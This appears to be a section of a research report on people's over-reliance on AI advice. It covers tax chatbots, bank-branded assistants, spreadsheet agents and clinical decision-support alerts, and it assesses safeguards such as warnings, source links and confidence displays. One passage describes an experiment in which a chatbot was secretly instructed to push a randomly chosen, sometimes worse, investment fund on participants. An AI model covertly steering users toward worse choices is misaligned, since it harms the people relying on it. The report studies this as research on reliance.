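The best-known test appeared in a March 2024 Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler, *TurboTax and H&R Block's AI chatbots are giving bad tax advice*. Two tax professionals helped Fowler assess the chatbots' answers. TurboTax's assistant failed on more than half of 16 questions, and H&R Block's gave unhelpful answers to more than 30%. Intuit, which owns TurboTax, then changed how its assistant picked answers, and the new version was unhelpful on a quarter of the questions. That is only four of the 16, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 52%.

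Fowler counted both wrong and irrelevant answers as failures, but the two carry different risks. One question concerned a California student attending college in Arizona. According to Thomson Reuters, H&R Block's assistant answered that she would have to file in both states, while TurboTax's offered general material on renters' credits and filing extensions. The Trusted Professional's *Tech Columnist* describes H&R Block's answer as wrong and TurboTax's as irrelevant. A taxpayer could act on the wrong answer, but would probably look elsewhere after getting the irrelevant one. Since TurboTax's failures were mostly irrelevant answers, its failure rate overstates the danger of over-reliance.

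A later review by a Vox columnist in 2025 found both assistants "less bad" and fairly restrained, but this is one person's experience and doesn't give an error rate. Standalone chatbots make tax errors too. In 2026, The Finance Buff asked several of them to calculate a retiree's federal tax. A free version of ChatGPT answered $325, while The Finance Buff's own calculator gave $1,640. These tests used different questions from Fowler's, so they don't show whether the built-in assistants are more accurate.

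A tax program can also leave the arithmetic to conventional software, which a chatbot may not be able to do. Keela Robison, a vice president at Intuit, told AARP that TurboTax did not use generative AI for calculations. She told Money (February 2026) that Intuit had tested the leading models and found them not yet reliable enough for tax preparation. Intuit has an interest in saying this because it sells the alternative. Correct arithmetic also doesn't help the employee with the home office if the software accepts her $1,000 and calculates her tax from it.

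Few taxpayers would think to double-check an answer from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that incorrect answers from the agency's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns.

All of these tests measured accuracy. None recorded whether taxpayers put the wrong answers on their returns.

In another experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave American participants six questions, which they could decline to answer, and let some of them consult an AI. Those with access to AI advice were less willing to admit that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. This suggests that a tax assistant could do harm, because a taxpayer who has an answer will probably carry on with it instead of admitting to not knowing and perhaps calling an accountant.

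### What an accuracy guarantee covers

Tax companies also reassure their customers in an unusual way, by offering guarantees. H&R Block presents its AI assistant as part of a service "all backed by" guarantees that include "100% accuracy." A customer could easily think the company guarantees every sentence the assistant writes.

The terms may cover much less. Suppose the IRS later asks the employee who wrongly claimed $1,000 for the missing $220 plus $15 in interest. A guarantee limited to calculation errors would pay nothing, because the software calculated correctly from a wrong entry. A guarantee that covered penalties and interest on any error would pay the $15. She owed the $220 in tax all along, so a company might refuse to pay it even if it accepted the blame. Before relying on a guarantee, a customer needs to know which errors and amounts it covers, and whether it applies to the assistant's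 advice.

Human help inside the same software raises similar questions. *TurboTax messed up my returns and now I owe $2,000* (Elliott, 2026) describes a customer whose human TurboTax Live expert missed that New York taxes his Connecticut pension.

Some vendors now sell guarantees to professionals as well. In June, Gaetano (2026) reported in *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* on an AI agent that is supposed to do nearly all the work on an individual return. A guarantee like this gives the vendor a reason to reduce errors, but it may also give the accountant a reason to check less.

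### The same chatbot with and without a bank's name

Surveys suggest that a bank's name should make people rely more on its AI. Deloitte surveyed almost 2,600 American bank customers, and 79% trusted the information on their banks' own websites, while 46% trusted the accuracy of generative AI's banking recommendations. The survey doesn't show how much they would trust an AI assistant on their bank's website. In Britain, 43% of adults named their bank as their most trusted source of financial advice, and 35% did not trust AI at all in banking, according to *UK consumers trust banks over AI for financial advice* (Salivio, 2026). That survey came from bunq, which is itself a bank.

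In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), each participant decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

For a given investment, one fund is always better, although the choice looks like a trade-off. If someone invests 50 units, the first fund's purchase fee leaves 48, and 91% of that is 43.68. The second fund's fee leaves 44, and 97% of that is 42.68. Growth in the index multiplies both figures equally, so the first fund is better whatever the market does. From 67 units upward, the second fund is better.

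The researchers secretly told a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini to promote one randomly chosen fund. The chatbot was presented to some participants neutrally, as an "AI advisor", and to others as a service from their bank. Another group chatted with human advisers, who earned a bonus for selling a particular fund. Without any advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund.

| Share who chose the better fund | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
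|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant as adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The bank's name made almost no difference to how often participants followed bad advice: 65.6% followed it from the neutral chatbot and 64.8% from the bank's. With about 300 people in each group, the label's true effect on over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from a 9-percentage-point decrease to a 7-point increase. An effect as large as the 20 points in this report's invented examples is therefore very unlikely in this setting.

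The setting differs from real embedding in important ways, however. Participants who saw the bank's chatbot also learned that the bank could profit from their choice. This disclosure was expected to make people more suspicious, but apparently did not. However, presenting the chatbot as the bank's could have raised reliance while the disclosure lowered it by a similar amount. The bank was also unnamed, and participants had no history as its customers. The chatbot was set up to argue for a fund, so people may have followed it more often than they would follow an assistant that had made a mistake.

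One result suggests that the bank label may help some people. Among participants who invested 66 units or less, 28.1% chose the better fund without advice. Good advice from the neutral chatbot raised this to 74.4%, and good advice from the bank's chatbot raised it to 85.6%. The difference between the chatbots may be real, but it is one of several subgroup comparisons, and these participants were no more likely to follow bad advice from the bank's chatbot than from the neutral one.

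Participants who invested more were no safer from a chatbot's bad advice. On their own, 87.7% of them chose correctly, but fewer than half did when either chatbot promoted the worse fund. They also had higher financial literacy on average, which suggests that expertise may not protect users. However, Greubel and colleagues point out that some may simply have picked the lower management fee, which happened to be the right choice for larger investments. A person using that shortcut would have had no good reply to a chatbot that argued against it.

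### Other ways a provider's identity can matter

*Whose Algorithm Says So* (Lourenço, Dellaert and Donkers, 2020) studied a large, representative Dutch sample using an automated pension tool. The algorithm was always the same, but it appeared to come from an insurance firm, a pension fund, a private comparison website or a government-sponsored one. People were more likely to accept the advice when they saw the firm as trustworthy and expert, and both perceptions depended on the type of firm.

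Lourenço and colleagues predicted that people would trust nonprofit firms more but see for-profit firms as more expert. If they were right, a bank's name could make people more confident in its competence but less confident in its motives, which might help explain why the bank label had so little effect in the fund experiment. The Dutch study measured acceptance of advice rather than over-reliance, because it did not include deliberately wrong advice. It also did not compare an established bank with a newcomer.

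Outside certification is another cue. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much to hand over to an adviser at a fictional online bank. The adviser was either a person or an AI called FinBot, which came with or without certification. The study's title suggests that certification may change how much people invest without changing how much they say they trust the adviser.

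A bank employee's involvement may increase customers' reliance on AI more than the bank's name does. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with a large European savings bank that tested whether customers benefit when a human adviser works with the AI. Greubel and colleagues report that adding the adviser can make customers more willing to follow the AI's advice. The advice came from the same bank with or without the adviser, so the experiment can't show what the bank's name contributes. The experiment resembles the *Lacey* case, where lawyers accepted AI research because a colleague had sent it.

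### Analysts and accountants

Professionals can often check an AI's answer without leaving the program. Bloomberg's assistant cites its sources, and a spreadsheet shows the formula behind each number. This helps most with errors of fact. Suppose an AI forecasts a company's sales from last year's revenue, but the company has since sold a division that earned a third of that revenue. An analyst who clicks on the revenue figure will find that it matches the filing, and will catch the mistake only by remembering the sale.

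Errors like this may become a larger share of the total as AI improves. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on building financial spreadsheets. On harder tasks, the workbooks still looked complete and well organized, but the financial models inside them were more often wrong. One agent counted 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46, and another built a monthly approximation instead of the required daily model. Stronger agents made far fewer errors in building the spreadsheets, but they misread instructions and made errors of professional judgment as often as weaker ones. The test did not measure whether an analyst would have accepted the workbooks.

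People often make errors in spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) combined laboratory experiments in which about 1,000 people built small spreadsheets from problems with known answers, and 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors. In one of the experiments, MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience did no better than beginners. An analyst may therefore be no worse off relying on a spreadsheet built by AI than on one built by a colleague.

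Somebody who builds a spreadsheet by hand usually understands how it works. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (2026), which studies publicly reported spreadsheet disasters, argues that when AI builds the spreadsheet, the user may lack this understanding from the start. It also points out that AI may make fewer typing slips but repeat the same mistake consistently. A wrong formula that an AI copies into 500 rows does more damage than one mistyped cell, but it is also easier to find, because a reviewer who knows what the formula should be can spot the error in any row.

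Accountants now face this problem with whole tax returns. The Professions Cloud's *AI Now Prepares the Return* (2026) describes products from Wolters Kluwer, Thomson Reuters and the startup Black Ore in which AI prepares the return before a person reviews it. An accountant who used to enter each figure from the client's documents will now see most of those figures for the first time in a finished return. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the planted errors in patient messages were doing a similar review, though accountants may miss a different share.

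### A small direct test

None of these studies showed long-standing users of a real product the same wrong answer, some inside the product and others in a chatbot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI that companies and other organizations offer to the public, also found that direct studies in real settings were rare. It adds that few researchers have studied how a branded interface affects users' judgment.

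A first comparison could use the home-office question. Researchers would recruit employees who have used the same tax program for several years and ask each to complete a practice return. Half would get help from an assistant inside the program and half from a chatbot in a separate window. Both would give the same identically worded wrong answer, that the employee can deduct $1,000. They would also give the same right answer to another question, so the researchers could measure under-reliance too.

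The main result would be the share of people in each group who enter the $1,000. About 100 people per group would be enough to detect a difference between 40% and 60%, but detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 per group. Another 100 people should complete the return without AI, because some employees already believe they can deduct a home office. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, checking and reliance separately. The researchers could ask people afterwards whether they had doubted the answer, and record whether they looked up the rule, whether they found it and what they entered.

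This test would measure the combined effect of name, position and interface. The name is now easier to test separately because TurboTax is available inside both Claude and ChatGPT. Another group could get the same wrong answer in a chatbot window under the tax program's name. If that group entered the $1,000 as often as people using the program itself, the name would probably matter more than where the answer appears.

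The researchers could test accountants by putting the same deduction into an AI-prepared return and asking them to review it. The client's wage statement, which shows that she is an employee, would be available on the same screen. The software could then record how many accountants opened the statement, and how many of those removed the deduction.

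## Choosing a safeguard against over-reliance

Suppose the test of the tax program finds that 60% of employees enter the $1,000. The company could put a warning under every answer, link to the IRS rule, show a confidence rating with each answer, or ask employees for their own answer before showing the assistant's. It could also point out contradictions in the assistant's answers, or offer training. Most of these safeguards take some of the user's time, and any of them can make people reject correct answers along with wrong ones.

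Researchers have mostly tested safeguards against over-reliance outside professional software, on short questions with one right answer. Their experiments are better evidence of how a safeguard works than of how many errors it would prevent in an office or clinic.

### Catching errors or accepting less of everything

A safeguard that helps users tell right outputs from wrong ones improves calibration. One that only makes them warier also reduces over-reliance, but it increases under-reliance. The table reuses the invented example in which users of embedded AI accepted 95% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones.

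| Per 1,000 outputs | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 855 of 900 | 60 of 100 |
| Users accept a third less of everything | 570 of 900 | 40 of 100 |
| Users catch a third of the errors they used to accept | 855 of 900 | 40 of 100 |

The two safeguards would look equally good in a study that counted only accepted errors. But the warier users reject another 285 correct outputs to stop 20 errors, about 14 for each error. If redoing each output takes two minutes, that is nine and a half hours of extra work, or nearly half an hour per error. A law firm might gladly spend that time on citations in a brief, but not on the wording of internal emails.

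### Standing warnings

A standing warning is a fixed line telling users that the AI can make mistakes. It is easy to add and takes almost no time to read. Because the same line appears under right and wrong answers, it can improve calibration only by prompting users to think again or check.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a warning with two other safeguards. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers mixed good advice with bad.

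One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw the words with the lowest model confidence highlighted in pink or red. A third group got the reasoning but had to work out the final answer themselves. The control group got plain advice. The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their own first answer. For the jars, advice was good if following it would have improved the participant's estimate, and any movement toward the advice counts as following it.

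| | Logic, good advice followed | Logic, bad advice followed | Jars, good advice followed | Jars, bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Warning | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, people who saw the warning followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, while the other two safeguards led people to follow less of both. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* cites this result as showing that a persistent disclaimer was the most effective safeguard in a complex problem-solving task, and recommends putting a warning on the chat screen. Its summary is fair for the logic questions but omits the jars, where no safeguard significantly improved calibration.

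Even the logic result is weak evidence. Bo and colleagues measured calibration as the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice. They compared this ratio with the control group's twelve times, across three safeguards and several ways of scoring the answers, and only the comparison behind this result was significant (p = 0.04). With twelve comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. The groups' final scores on the logic questions did not differ significantly.

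Participants also saw the warning only four times. Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade as people learn to ignore it, as clinicians do with computerized alerts. They suggest showing warnings only where errors are especially likely, which the software would have to predict at least roughly.

### Source links

A link lets the user compare the AI's answer with the original text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links with 308 American adults, who answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both.

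| Share who gave the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With links | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

(People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. But professional products usually give an explanation as well, so the more relevant comparison is between the second and fourth rows, where adding links to an explanation cut acceptance of wrong answers only from 83% to 77%.

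Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one in every task that offered them. On average, participants opened at least one in about a quarter of those tasks. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while they worked with ChatGPT, and the rate was 64%, perhaps because they knew a researcher was following their work.

Links can raise trust even when people don't open them, because people take them as a sign that the answer would hold up if checked. Several of Theta's users wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag." When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although only 28% opened one. Most of that rise probably came from people who opened no links, since the average among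 those who did would otherwise have had to exceed 6.7 to account for all of it.

That confidence did not clearly lead to more errors. When Theta was wrong, people who left the links unopened rejected its answer 24% of the time, compared with 20% when there were no links. People who opened a source rejected the wrong answer 37% of the time and took about twice as long over the task, but they may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the source they opened usually contained the right information.

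Physicians can make a similar mistake even after reading the evidence closely. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a dermatology assistant that answers from guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They had to rate whether each passage supported the assistant's answer before revising their own.

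The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the cases where either the physician or the assistant, but not both, was right at first.

| Physician's view of the passages | Switched to the assistant's right answer | Kept own right answer when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
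| None supported its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer nearly always resisted it. Those who thought they saw support gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove a wrong answer, even though no passage could prove one.

The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the ratings at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answers might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds, so the passages may not have caused the whole difference. The study also had no group without passages. To measure how much the evidence misleads people, researchers would have to present the same wrong answer with passages on the topic, with passages that contradict the answer, and with no passages.

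Chanda and colleagues suggest marking whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. A link to a general page on home-office deductions would help the employee much less than the sentence that limits the $5 rule to the self-employed.

### Confidence displays and hedged wording

If an AI is right more often when its confidence is high, showing that confidence should help users decide which answers to check. People respond strongly to how confidence is worded. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's," and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's." If an AI hedged every answer, users would reject nearly all of them, so it needs to hedge mainly when it is more likely to be wrong.

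In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could tell language models' right answers from their wrong ones. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that their wording did not convey.

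In a second experiment, the explanations described the model as "not sure," "somewhat sure" or "sure." When the researchers analyzed only the responses where this wording matched the model's real confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgments.

Although matched wording improved participants' judgment, it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time. Professionals who can look up the answer should benefit more, so a confidence display makes the most sense next to a good source.

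Highlighting individual uncertain words is harder to interpret. The highlights may mark a harmless choice between "doctor" and "physician" but miss a wrong dose that the model gave a high probability. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who saw highlighted words spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. They also followed less of the good advice on the logic questions, though that difference could be due to chance.

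Some products may show users the model's own stated confidence, which can fail as a safeguard when the model has been misled. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports tests that added misleading but authoritative-sounding information to diagnostic cases. The models' stated confidence was then about the same for right and wrong answers. An AI in a health record system reads other clinicians' notes, so a specialist's mistaken diagnosis might mislead it in the same way, and the confidence display would not warn the physician.

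### Making users answer first or wait

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. In AI tools, the software may hold back its answer for a few seconds or ask users to commit to their own answer first. According to the paper, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed that forcing functions reduce over-reliance more than ordinary explanations do. The paper adds that stricter versions led to better decisions but were less pleasant to use.

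Later results are more mixed. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give to language models in decisions, notes that forcing functions made automation bias worse in some studies. People also still over-rely a lot on advice when they have to answer first. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone had to answer alone before seeing any advice, and the control group still followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions.

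Leaving out the final answer is another way to make people think, and it shows the drawback of doing so most clearly. In the jar task, it reduced the share of bad advice that people followed from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share of good advice they followed from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, participants spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did. Some may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth doing because they didn't expect to need the result.

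A clinician who answers 50 messages a day and waits 30 seconds before seeing each AI draft loses 25 minutes a day, probably more than the drafts save. Asking a lawyer to write the brief before seeing the AI's version would remove the reason for buying the AI.

A smaller commitment may be enough if it targets the most dangerous error, such as the misjudged urgency in the ketoacidosis draft. Before showing the draft, the software could ask the physician to read the patient's message and rate its urgency as "today," "this week" or "routine." The rating would take a few seconds and give the physician an independent judgment to compare with the AI's. Nobody appears to have tested this step, and physicians might learn to click "routine" without thinking.

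### Showing contradictions, alternatives and reasoning

Software can ask a model the same question several times, or ask different models, and show the user where the answers conflict. It can also check a single answer for contradictions. Both methods warn the user only when they find a conflict, so users may tire of these warnings more slowly than they would of a permanent disclaimer.

The best evidence concerns contradictions within an answer. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

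Kim and colleagues did not insert these contradictions themselves, and three questions are too few to rule out that people just found them easier to answer. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how many right answers people would reject because of a harmless contradiction. The method also fails when the AI makes the same mistake every time. If the tax assistant always wrongly tells employees they can deduct $1,000, asking it five times will only make the answer look more reliable.

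Listing alternatives went badly in a trial with doctors, although it seems like a milder version of the same idea. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group worked alone, one saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, one saw its ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and one saw its step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

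Doctors routinely list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on an answer too early. Yet when GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw such a list gave the same diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw a single diagnosis repeated the error 25% to 31% of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time. The list may have made the AI look as if it had already considered the alternatives.

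Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures barely support this, because these radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no reasoning. More of the gain probably came from accepting correct diagnoses. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it gave a list.

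### Training

Training is meant to teach people where AI goes wrong and how to check its output. Unlike the other safeguards, it does not slow down each task, but it takes time up front. A 20-hour course for 500 physicians takes 10,000 hours of their time in total.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed AI training, including lessons on evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. Half of them got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in the two groups consulted the AI, according to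 NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

After statistical adjustment, physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, these physicians scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

Physicians still over-relied on AI after twenty hours of training. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

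The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. General lessons about hallucinations may not be enough, because a lawyer also needs to know that a particular tool rarely invents cases but sometimes misstates real ones. Feedback may also matter, as it did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. A firm could therefore build its course around errors from the tool its lawyers use and show each lawyer which ones they missed.

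### Rules that assume people can check

Some laws treat users' ability to check a recommendation as a safeguard in itself. US law excludes certain clinical decision support software from medical device rules if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies this test in its guidance.

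Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and override their output. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a company needs to confirm which date applies to its product. Many features that draft emails or search for cases may not count as high-risk.

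Both rules are sensible minimums, because nobody can check an answer whose basis is hidden. But the dermatology physicians could see the basis, and it still seems to have misled some of them. Neither rule specifies what share of errors users must catch. A hospital that wants to know what share its own users catch has to ask the vendor or measure it.

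## Testing whether the safeguard still works inside the software

Suppose the tax company adds a link to the IRS rule because, in a test on a plain web page, the link cut the share of employees who claimed the $1,000. The same link could be less effective inside the tax program. The program already shows reminders about missing forms and offers to upgrade, so users may have learned to ignore small notices. The program's name appears on every screen, while the link is one gray line. Many people also file close to the deadline, and following the link means leaving the return, finding the right sentence on an IRS page and coming back.

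But the program also gives the company options that a chatbot doesn't. It already holds the employee's wage statement and could show it next to the answer. It could block a home-office deduction until she confirms that she is self-employed. A chatbot can ask the same question, but it can't stop her from filing. The program can also record who opens the link, so the company would find out if almost nobody does.

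The best evidence on how these effects work out comes from medicine, because hospitals put warnings into their software long before generative AI.

### Warnings that clinicians override

Clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of the 4.4 million alerts that software produced for 5.1 million prescribed medications, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts per medication. Clinicians recorded no reason for the override in 37.7% of cases.

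*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports that the override rate elsewhere can be as low as 49%, and that clinicians are often right to override. For example, an alert may concern a drug that the patient has taken safely for years. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the danger that dismissing alerts becomes a habit and the clinician then dismisses a true one. When reviewers in the Saudi study examined a sample of alerts, drug allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode wrongly.

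Alert overrides don't seem to decline over time. At two large academic medical centers, the override rate for drug allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. The review adds that fatigue from one type of alert may make physicians less responsive to other types. If so, physicians already tired of alerts in a health record system would be less likely to respond to a new warning about AI errors there than in a standalone chatbot.

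None of these studies tested warnings about AI drafts, so they can't show how large that disadvantage is.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult feature uses GPT-4o to look for mistakes in what clinicians enter into the health record. The feature is meant to catch the clinician's errors rather than the AI's, but Penda, like anyone adding a safeguard, had to get busy people to read a warning and act on it.

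In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get the AI's opinion. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use grew from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. It recommends looking for alternatives to tools that run only on request, because overconfident clinicians won't use them. A "check this draft" button would have the same weakness, since the people who most need it are sure the draft is right.

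The second version of Penda's tool, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes an important field. A green checkmark means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to read. A red pop-up marks a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version over 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. For the clinicians without it, the software ran in "shadow mode", generating and recording alerts but not showing them, so the researchers could see how often a problem would have gone away without any warning.

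At first, the required pop-up made little difference. Whether or not clinicians saw the alerts, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 12.7% afterwards.

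Penda made these changes at around the same time, so it's unclear from the results which of them helped. Some clinicians never really took part, which can't be seen from the average. Toward the end of the study, the rate began to rise again among those who left the most alerts unresolved.

The timing of alerts also mattered. Penda had considered showing them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A law firm could have the same problem if its software flagged a doubtful case only after the lawyer had described it to the client.

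Penda's main measure, the share of visits that ended with a red alert, records whether the clinician's work passed the AI's check, and the AI isn't always right. Independent physicians also judged a sample of the visits without knowing about the tool.

| AI Consult's last response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
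| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colors were informative, since errors were twice as common under red as under green. But the physicians found no serious error in about a third of the treatment plans left in red, so a clinician who tried to clear every alert would change some sound plans. They also found errors in a third of the plans with a green checkmark, and the checkmark could reassure a clinician who would otherwise have looked again. These figures are rough because physicians who judged the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

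### What the later trial found

A randomized trial of AI Consult then ran between April and July 2025, with 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. This time there were no added incentives to follow the alerts. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in summer 2026.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28% of cases. Requiring people to acknowledge a warning evidently makes them click, but many then follow only part of the advice or none of it.

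Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the results slightly favored the tool but were also compatible with no effect. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

An alert can still make a large difference in a single case. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart murmur she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The officer had gathered new evidence by listening to the child's heart, instead of just choosing between her own opinion and the AI's. A safeguard on AI drafts could also aim to get physicians to gather new evidence, for example by telling them what to ask the patient.

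### When the AI agrees with a mistake

The first version of AI Consult also gave some bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 uses of it from mid-2024. They judged 115 of the AI's responses potentially harmful, and clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of those (58%). Yet clinicians acted on only about 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient. All the clinicians using the tool had received an introduction that covered its limitations, including that it could make errors.

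The 58% overstates how often the AI led clinicians astray. A later audit of the responses rated most serious found that many had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so clinicians counted as adopting the advice if they changed nothing. Good advice usually required them to change something. This difference partly explains why their calibration looks so poor.

Cases where the user and the AI make the same mistake still matter when choosing a safeguard. A safeguard that asks users for their own answer first, and warns them only if the AI disagrees, would not warn them in these cases. A link to the relevant guideline could help if the user opened it.

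### Keeping the AI's result on record

Professional software usually keeps a record of what the AI suggested and what the user did. This record helps employers find users who don't check the suggestions, but it may also make users reluctant to disagree with the AI.

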